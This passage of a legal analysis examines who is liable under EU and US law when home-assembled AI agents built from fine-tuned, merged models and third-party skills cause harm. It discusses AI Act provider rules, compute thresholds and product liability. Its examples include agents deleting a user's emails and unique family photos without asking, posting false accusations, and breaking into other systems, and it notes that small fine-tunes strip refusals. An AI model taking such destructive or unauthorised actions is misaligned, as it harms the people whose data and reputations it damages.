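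| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Disclosing deepfakes and some published text, plus monitoring and human oversight if the system is high-risk |

A model or system can be on the market even if it is free, but only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". According to the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, occasional supplies by hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. Someone who uploads a single fine-tune for fun is therefore probably not a provider. An account that has published thousands of models is harder to classify, because the regularity of supply also matters under the handbook.

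An assembler who runs an assistant for private purposes is not a deployer under the AI Act. The definition in Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' obligations during a "purely personal non-professional activity". Neither provision covers a freelance bookkeeper who lets the same assistant answer clients' emails, because that use is professional.

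The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, regardless of who might get hurt. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a social experiment, could therefore have a good claim to it. But a court might disagree. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in EU data protection law did not cover publishing information about other people on an open website. The result under the AI Act could be different, because its exemption depends more on whether the activity is professional.

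The personal-use exemption in Article 2(10) covers only deployers, but the assembler also builds the system. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system for one's "own use" can count as putting it into service. Read literally, this could make someone the provider of a system that only they use. That would be an odd result for a product law, but it would change little for most home assistants. The main duties for an ordinary system are the transparency rules in Article 50, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI agent but not testing whether the agent deletes files.

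### What open-source release changes

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. An open-source agent that writes to people could therefore still have to meet those rules.

A different exemption applies to open-source models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), their providers need not keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. One reason for the exemption is that an open release already gives outsiders much information. Chae and colleagues' findings on model cards give reason to doubt this, since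 many popular models have little or no safety information.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for access. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. A model is not exempt if its licence requires companies above a certain number of users to get a further licence, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users. A model under Apache 2.0 can qualify. The Commission also accepts proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, so a model whose licence has a few narrow prohibitions might still qualify.

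The exemption does not apply to the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most models that run on ordinary home computers took far less computation to train, so their developers usually have no duty under the Act's model rules to assess how dangerous they are.

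### High-risk uses and the 2026 amendments

The Act's most demanding rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems for recruitment or credit scoring and safety components in regulated products. Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider takes over the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- They put their own name on a high-risk system.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
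- They change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee in its assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or changes its purpose. A change that makes a system less safe is therefore not a substantial modification if the system is not high-risk and its purpose stays the same.

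A system's purpose can change without any technical work. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, a company's human resources department uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. An assembler who offered a home-built agent to a local business for the same purpose could also become the provider of a high-risk system.

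*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended these rules in July 2026. When someone takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider must now give them enough documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and provide technical access for testing. Assemblers cannot count on this help, because a provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating, in a sentence or two, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

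Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. Open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how this requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

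A new ban is more relevant to the deepfake models on public hubs. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the ban if the system is meant for this, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The amending law's explanatory notes list refusal training and data cleaning among the possible safeguards.

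The amendments do not define a significant technical modification, so it is unclear whether an evening of fine-tuning counts as one. If it does not, suppliers of image systems will have to plan for users doing such fine-tuning. It is also unclear how a ban on systems applies to an adapter uploaded by itself. The ban on use applies only to deployers, so it may not cover someone who makes such images at home for personal reasons, although criminal law may.

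### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Article 25 concerns systems, and the Act has no equivalent rule for models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

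For many language models, a simple formula gives an estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, takes

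6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The threshold is therefore 500,000 times the compute used for this fine-tuning. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so a fine-tuner would have to train on more than a third of the original number of tokens, or over 5 trillion, to become a provider.

In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a data-centre chip that can carry out 989 trillion operations a second but runs at half that speed in practice. One such chip would finish the fine-tuning in about 16 minutes but would need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

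A modifier who does not know how much computation the original training took, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of a fixed figure as the threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose if its training computation exceeds 10²³. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this fallback is about a seventh of the ordinary threshold, but still about 70,000 times the computation the fine-tuning would use.

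The rule is harder to apply to derivatives that involve no new training. Quantisation uses almost no computation, so it is very unlikely to reach the threshold. Merging also uses little, but under the guidelines a model's estimated cumulative total includes the computation used to train the merged weights. That instruction concerns the test for systemic risk, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the one-third rule. If it does, merging two complete models could by itself pass the threshold, because the computation used to train each original model would count. If only the extra training of each fine-tune counts, which seems more sensible for models with a shared base, nearly every community merge would fall far below the threshold.

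*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether one person's successive modifications add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. A chain of hobbyists who each make one change would be even harder to assess. The draft guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if their training pushed a model's total training compute past 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Hacker and Holweg, who worked from that draft, supported this test because it would stop people from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by dividing up the work. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines does not include it.

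### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It expects a modification above the threshold to change a model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that use it. It also expects such a modification to involve enough new data to justify a separate description of the training material. For models with systemic risk, it says the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification.

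The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify small and large models unequally. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and expects the number to grow as people use more computing power to modify models.

These are reasonable arguments for sparing hobbyists from paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 harmless examples of 200 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 100,000 tokens, or one 50-millionth of the threshold. Yet in Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 examples were enough to remove most of the refusals of a Llama model this size.

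The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the one-third figure is only indicative. In the FAQ, however, the Commission says modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass the threshold. Even the broader test might not cover a model that has stopped refusing requests, because its generality and capabilities may not have changed. The Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a small model would not normally present it, even if it complied with requests for help with a crime.

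### Who answers for a change below the threshold

According to Orrick, neither the AI Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modified model complies when the change is too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under their own name.

Leaving the duty with the original provider makes little sense for open-weight models. The provider often doesn't know about the modification, and the Act doesn't require modifiers to report it. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and recover the cost of fines. Such terms may work when a company licenses a model to a few known customers, but they would be almost impossible to enforce against anonymous users of an open-weight model. Orrick also warns that a provider who imposes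 them could lose its open-source exemption.

The exception for names could matter more, since people who publish fine-tunes usually give them new names. Specialists disagree about how widely it applies. Hacker and Holweg think that a company that calls its assistant "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a model provider, because it uses its own reputation to win trust in the model, but that a company that uses a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" should not. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name. The firm added prompts and access to company documents, and concluded that it was not a model provider because it had barely changed the model's risks.

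Settling who the provider is would still do little for safety in most home systems. A modifier who becomes a provider must document the modification, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. If the model qualifies as open-source, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. None of these duties requires the modifier to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. But for a model with systemic risk, the new provider would have to assess and reduce the risks.

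The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues note that someone who modifies such a model could therefore have duties before the original provider does. They describe a cautious approach of documenting every change, and a more pragmatic one of assuming that the duties apply only after a clear change in behaviour or risk, or above the compute threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

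### Judging a change by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose a test that considers the consequences of a modification as well as the computation it uses. A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold would normally become a provider. A modifier below it would assess what could go wrong because of the change, and would become a provider if the assessment revealed major risks. The method draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are.

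Hacker and Holweg's examples show how their approach would lead to different results from the Commission's rule. Fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen industrial data would usually leave the modifier's status unchanged, but even a small amount of training on hate speech could make the modifier a provider. In another example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports about misconduct in an organisation, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. Hacker and Holweg would treat the company as a provider under the general rules because it could have foreseen the risk from the data.

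The test also covers changes that involve no training. A written instruction to a model would not normally count as a substantial change, but an instruction to deceive people might. Connecting a model to a folder of ordinary company documents would rarely count as one. If outdated maintenance manuals in such a folder led to an injury, the paper would leave the matter to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, because the fault lay in the choice of documents and not in the model.

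This better fits what can go wrong in an assembled system, but it is weak in the cases hobbyists are most likely to face. Training a model on everyday questions and answers can weaken its refusals, but the data look harmless, so reviewing them would probably not reveal the problem. To detect it, the modifier would have to test the model before and after the change. Hacker and Holweg consider a rule requiring thorough testing of every fine-tune, but reject it as too burdensome for people without the necessary skills or staff. A possible compromise would be a short standard set of harmful requests that a model hub could run automatically.

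Their proposal is also not the law. It applies Article 25 to models by analogy, and they accept that other interpretations are possible. They argue partly that a narrower reading would leave nobody responsible if someone fine-tuned a powerful model to produce hate speech. That is a strong reason to change the rule, but a weaker reason to impose duties on hobbyists under the current one.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

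The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware, including components supplied separately. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who develop a product, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. As in the AI Act, the product can be free, but it must be supplied as part of a commercial activity.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to design products securely, supply them with secure default settings, list their main software components and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. A company that sold an assistant built on OpenClaw would therefore have to consider whether leaving the sandbox off by default was acceptable. It would also have to choose its open-source components carefully.

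The reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). They also cover products that were already on the market.

| What the manufacturer discovers | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in the product | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |
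| A severe incident has affected the product's security | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside these rules, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. An "open-source software steward" has more duties than a contributor but fewer than a manufacturer. It is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the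 software, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. Regulators cannot fine it for breaking these rules and, unlike a manufacturer, it does not have to supply secure default settings.

The foundation behind OpenClaw may well be a steward if the software's intended users include businesses. The author of a free skill would usually have no duties, but a publisher who makes money from one has a weaker claim to be acting non-commercially. An example is the publisher of money-radar, a skill that put paid referral links into an agent's financial advice. Merely hosting open-source software does not make a site its supplier. It is less clear whether the law covers model weights on their own, because it defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses.

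The Cyber Resilience Act also covers alignment failures poorly. Under the Act, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and it must be reported only if someone has exploited it. Nobody attacked Summer Yue's agent before it began deleting her emails, so a failure like that would be hard to classify as an exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, though a maintainer might still want to know about it.

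If the assembler in the photo archive case lived in the EU and used the agent only for private purposes, neither law would clearly have required anyone to test the complete system. The upstream developers would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, except where the open-source exemption applied, but would probably have no duty to assess risks in models small enough for a home computer. The fine-tuners and the makers of the merge and the quantised copy would probably not be providers, because they used too little computation or were not acting commercially, although the treatment of merges is uncertain. Hosting the files would not by itself make the model hub a provider. If a foundation supported the agent framework, it might have to report an exploited security flaw, but no outsider exploited one here. The skill authors would have no duties under the Cyber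 Resilience Act if they shared their work non-commercially. The assembler would be exempt from a deployer's duties. Even if a court treated them as the provider of their own system, their main duty would be to make clear that the posts came from an AI, which would not have prevented the loss of the photos or the false accusation.

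## Compensation for harm under European product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive that has been the EU's main law on compensation for defective products. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The first printed version gave a start date that was wrong by one day, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A model released in 2025 may therefore fall under the older law.

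### Liability without fault

Under the new directive, a person claiming compensation must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a home computer or on a company's servers. The directive mentions AI systems but not models or weights. Hacker and Holweg take it to cover models too. Their reading seems stronger than the alternative, because the directive covers software on the grounds that running it can cause damage, and the weights largely determine what a running model does. A developer might reply that the directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and that weights do nothing until a runtime loads them.

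A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, which other products they are likely to combine it with, and whether it can keep learning after release. A maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, but a product's presentation does affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. It is hard to say how much safety the public may expect from a free model with "uncensored" in its name.

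No contract can limit this liability towards an injured person, so supplying a model "as is" is no defence against that person's claim. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover the compensation from that firm.

### Which losses count

Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The rules are stricter for data than for property. Someone can claim for a damaged laptop that they use for both work and private life, but not for lost files that they use even partly for work.

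Compensation for lost data includes the cost of recovering it. If the victim can restore the files from a backup at no cost, there may be no material loss to compensate. Distress is a non-material loss, which courts can compensate only as far as national law allows. This limit matters when family photos are lost, because they usually have no market price.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault when the agent harms people, but not when it loses their money. Victims can still claim for such losses under other national laws.

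### The possible defendants

| Defendant | When they are liable |
|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component that the maker integrated or allowed someone else to integrate |
| Maker of a component | The component is defective and made the whole product defective |
| Person who substantially modifies a product | They then supply it, or put it into service, commercially, and the original maker did not control the change |
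| Importer, or the maker's authorised representative | The maker is based outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company, such as a warehouse operator | The maker is based outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | The victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online platform | The same as for a distributor, but only if consumers can buy from traders on the platform and it gives the impression that it, or a trader it controls, supplies the product |

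If several of them are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

A company that sells an agent is liable for another firm's skill if it presents that skill as part of its own product. It is not responsible for every skill a customer adds, and it does not consent to the addition of a skill merely by making it technically possible or by recommending some brands.

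The platform rule would seldom help someone harmed by a free skill from ClawHub or a free model from Hugging Face. Most uploaders are not traders selling to consumers, and few users would think the site itself had made the file. A platform that does more than host is liable in its other role, for instance as the product's importer.

### Whether an assembler can be a manufacturer

The directive's definition of "manufacturer" includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Read on its own, that wording fits a user who assembles an AI system.

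A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Both terms require commercial activity. Putting a product into service means first using it "in the course of a commercial activity" when nobody has already placed it on the market. An assembler who builds an assistant for private use can therefore be a manufacturer and still owe no compensation under the directive. A freelance bookkeeper who builds one to handle clients' email has a much weaker defence, because the bookkeeper first uses it for business.

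The rule on modified products leads to the same result. Someone who substantially modifies a product and "puts it into service" becomes its manufacturer. The directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one. Otherwise, on a literal reading, nobody could put the modified version into service, because the original product has usually been on the market already. Even then, the modifier counts as the manufacturer only if their use is commercial.

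For people who modify models commercially, much depends on what counts as substantial. The directive first refers to product safety law. If that sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

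Fine-tuning that removes most of a model's refusals would clearly meet the second condition. It might not meet the first if the upstream developer had foreseen it, as OpenAI arguably did when it tested harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release. A developer's careful testing could therefore make it harder to hold a later modifier liable.

Hacker and Holweg think the threshold should come from the AI Act instead, so that whoever becomes a new provider under that Act also becomes a new manufacturer. They reject the definition in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, under which changes by the end user are not substantial. Using one definition for the AI Act and product liability law would be simpler for companies. But if courts also adopted the Commission's one-third rule, almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by this route, however dangerous the change. A company that sells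 a fine-tune under its own name could still be liable, because anyone who puts their name on a product counts as its manufacturer.

Someone who modifies a product can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part their changes did not affect. For example, a person who replaced a car's brakes could use this defence if the airbag was faulty. The defence is difficult to use after full fine-tuning of a model, because that can change every weight.

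### Open-source software and open weights

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Contributing code to a project or putting it in a public repository does not make the activity commercial. The activity is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or requires users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by a non-profit organisation is normally non-commercial.

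When a company builds free software written by volunteers into a product and sells it, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that software. For example, a firm that sold a ready-made assistant based on OpenClaw could not send an injured customer to OpenClaw's contributors for compensation.

It is unclear whether open-weight models qualify as open-source software. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, study, change and pass on. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, and developers often keep back the training data needed to study a model properly. Some licences also forbid certain uses. However, people can change a model by fine-tuning its weights, much as programmers change a program by editing its code.

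Whether weights qualify for the exclusion has limited practical importance. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tune non-commercially has not placed it on the market, and so has a defence even if weights do not qualify. The main difference is that, without the exclusion, the hobbyist would have to prove this defence in court. A company that releases weights commercially cannot rely on the exclusion, however open the licence. For large developers, the harder question is whether a free release is commercial. The directive recognises that a free product can have a business purpose, and giving away a model to attract customers to paid services looks like an example.

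### Help with evidence

Claimants rarely know how a product works internally. If they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from existing material. The court can protect trade secrets and can also order the claimant to disclose evidence.

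A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

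A further presumption covers complex technology. If proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the harm. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty.

These rules work best against a company that sold the whole system. The claimant can then treat the system as one product, and the company will have most of the evidence. In a home-built system, the photo skill, the merge and a lost instruction might each explain a deletion. If all three are equally plausible, each has about a one-in-three chance of being the cause, and a court may not consider that likely. The logs are probably on the assembler's computer, and the directive's disclosure rules do not apply to people outside the case. A victim suing the author of a skill would have to get the logs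 through national procedure or with the assembler's help.

### How far national laws have got

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the law applies from 9 December and keeps the exception for non-commercial open-source software.

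In states that miss the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts there will have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, but they have some choice over the development-risk defence. This protects a manufacturer who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and eight other states were keeping the defence, while Finland's draft left it out. AI developers might well use the defence, because a model's behaviour is hard to predict. It would be a weak defence for a danger that ordinary testing reveals, because the standard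 is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the developer knew.

Denmark's draft would make distributors liable for damage unless they could show they were not negligent. Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits all these differences.

### Who pays for the photos and the accusation

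Suppose the agent in the photo archive case deleted the photos in Germany in 2027, and every part of the system was released after the new rules began to apply. The directive covers this kind of loss as long as the relative did not use the photos for work. It does not matter that the relative never bought or installed anything.

A person harmed by such a system would have difficulty finding someone to claim from. The assembler used the system privately. The fine-tuners, the makers of the merge and the quantised copy, the skill authors and the contributors to the framework are not liable if they acted non-commercially. The upstream developers have the most money and may have released their models commercially, but they can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release.

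Hacker and Holweg suggest settling such disputes by comparing the original model with the modified one. If, for example, the original deleted unique photos in 1 of 1,000 simulated clean-ups and the merged model did so in 60, the modification would be the main cause and whoever made it would be responsible. If both versions often deleted photos, the original developer could be liable too. The test is harder to apply to this agent because its behaviour also depended on its memory, skills and persona file, and because a merge has several original models to test.

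The relative would therefore probably get nothing under the directive. The result could change if the photo skill had cost even a few euros, because its author would then have supplied it commercially. A photo organiser that deletes the only copy of a picture without asking is probably defective, though its author could reply that the assembler caused the problem by giving the agent too much access. If a company had sold the same combination as a finished assistant, it would be liable for a defect in any part it had supplied. The assembler's carelessness would not reduce what the company owed the relative.

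The stranger has an even weaker claim. The law does not cover damage to reputation or the loss of a job that results from it. If the accusation caused a recognised psychological illness, the stranger could in principle claim compensation for it, including lost income, but would face the same shortage of defendants.

Both victims would do better to consider a claim against the assembler under ordinary national law, which usually requires fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to ask what each person could reasonably have done, given their control over the system. The assembler could have made the archive read-only, kept a backup and checked posts before publication. A court might well find it careless to do none of these, but the victims would have to prove carelessness.

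In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions that its software generated, if it failed to act once it knew of them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to AI models and to people who customise them. For a home-built agent, this suggests that the assembler is responsible, because the assembler can delete a defamatory post and stop the agent, while an upstream developer who learns of the post can do neither.

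### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output, though the victim would still have had to establish the fault. The presumption could have applied to a private user who materially interfered with the system's operating conditions. This might have covered an assembler who rewrote a persona file and removed permission checks.

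The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg say the withdrawal may have been hasty and leaves a significant gap, especially in enforcement.

Recent incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

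The split does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counts the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law (interview in Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not provide for compensation. Yet not all of the proposals would help the victims of a home-built agent. Van Sparrentak wants a law that covers how AI is developed and tested, which would mainly affect companies. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba wants to bring back the withdrawn directive, which could help the relative and the stranger more, since its presumption could apply to private users.

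## Compensation for harm under United States law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. Compensation depends mostly on state law, much of which judges have developed case by case, so it varies between states. President Trump's administration is relying on this law to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

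But courts have decided few cases about harm by AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic also considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

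### Negligence

Negligence law applies to hobbyists as well as companies, whether or not anyone sold anything. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

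B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a backup costs $60 and that, without one, there is a 2 per cent chance of losing photos worth $5,000 to their owner. P × L is then $100, so it would be careless not to make the backup. Making the archive read-only takes a minute, so leaving out that precaution would be careless even if the danger were much smaller.

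Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows P for a particular home-built agent. But an assembler would struggle to argue that the risk was negligible, because in the OpenClaw tests by Wang and colleagues, agents that nobody had attacked took the harmful action without asking in about a quarter of cases.

Carelessness is easier to prove against a skill author than against someone who made or changed the weights. If a photo skill tells the agent to delete duplicates without checking that another copy exists, a jury can read that instruction and decide whether it was careless. A fine-tuner's mistake may not be visible in either the training data or the weights, so the victim would have to show that a reasonable hobbyist would have tested the model and found the problem.

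An "as is" licence may prevent the assembler from suing a component's maker, but not the relative or the stranger.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products. If a product left the factory with a flaw that was not part of its design, the maker is liable however careful it was. Claims that the design itself was defective are harder to prove, because in many states the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

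Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. It defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have applied this idea to information and software with different results:

- In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one.
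- In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product. A charitable foundation had developed it, and it was not distributed commercially.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

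None of these cases settles whether weights alone are a product. A developer could argue that weights are only numbers and that a model's output is information, like the contents of a book. A victim could reply that the developer distributes identical copies to a mass market of users who cannot inspect them for faults. The victim's argument is stronger for the deleted photos, where the agent behaved like a faulty machine, than for the false accusation, where the harm came from words.

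Even if weights are a product, strict product liability normally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing such things, so it would seldom apply to a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tune or skill. A company that releases free weights to attract paying customers is more exposed to it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would instead apply the existing rule that people who carry out ultrahazardous activities are liable however careful they are.

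### Makers of component parts

Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is usually liable in only two situations. Either the part was itself defective and caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product, and this made the product defective.

The doctrine protected the chemical company DuPont in lawsuits over jaw implants that Vitek had made with DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. Courts generally rejected their claims because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants.

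An upstream developer could use the same defence, because it supplies a general-purpose model and has no say in which folders an assembler lets the agent change. The defence would be weaker if the model had a dangerous fault, such as a tendency to ignore commands to stop, or if the developer had helped design the finished system. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app.

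A hobbyist's fine-tune is also a component, and it could itself be defective if the training made the model misbehave in response to ordinary requests. Skill authors can less easily claim that they supply a general-purpose part, because someone who writes a photo organiser, for example, knows that it will handle photos their owners want to keep.

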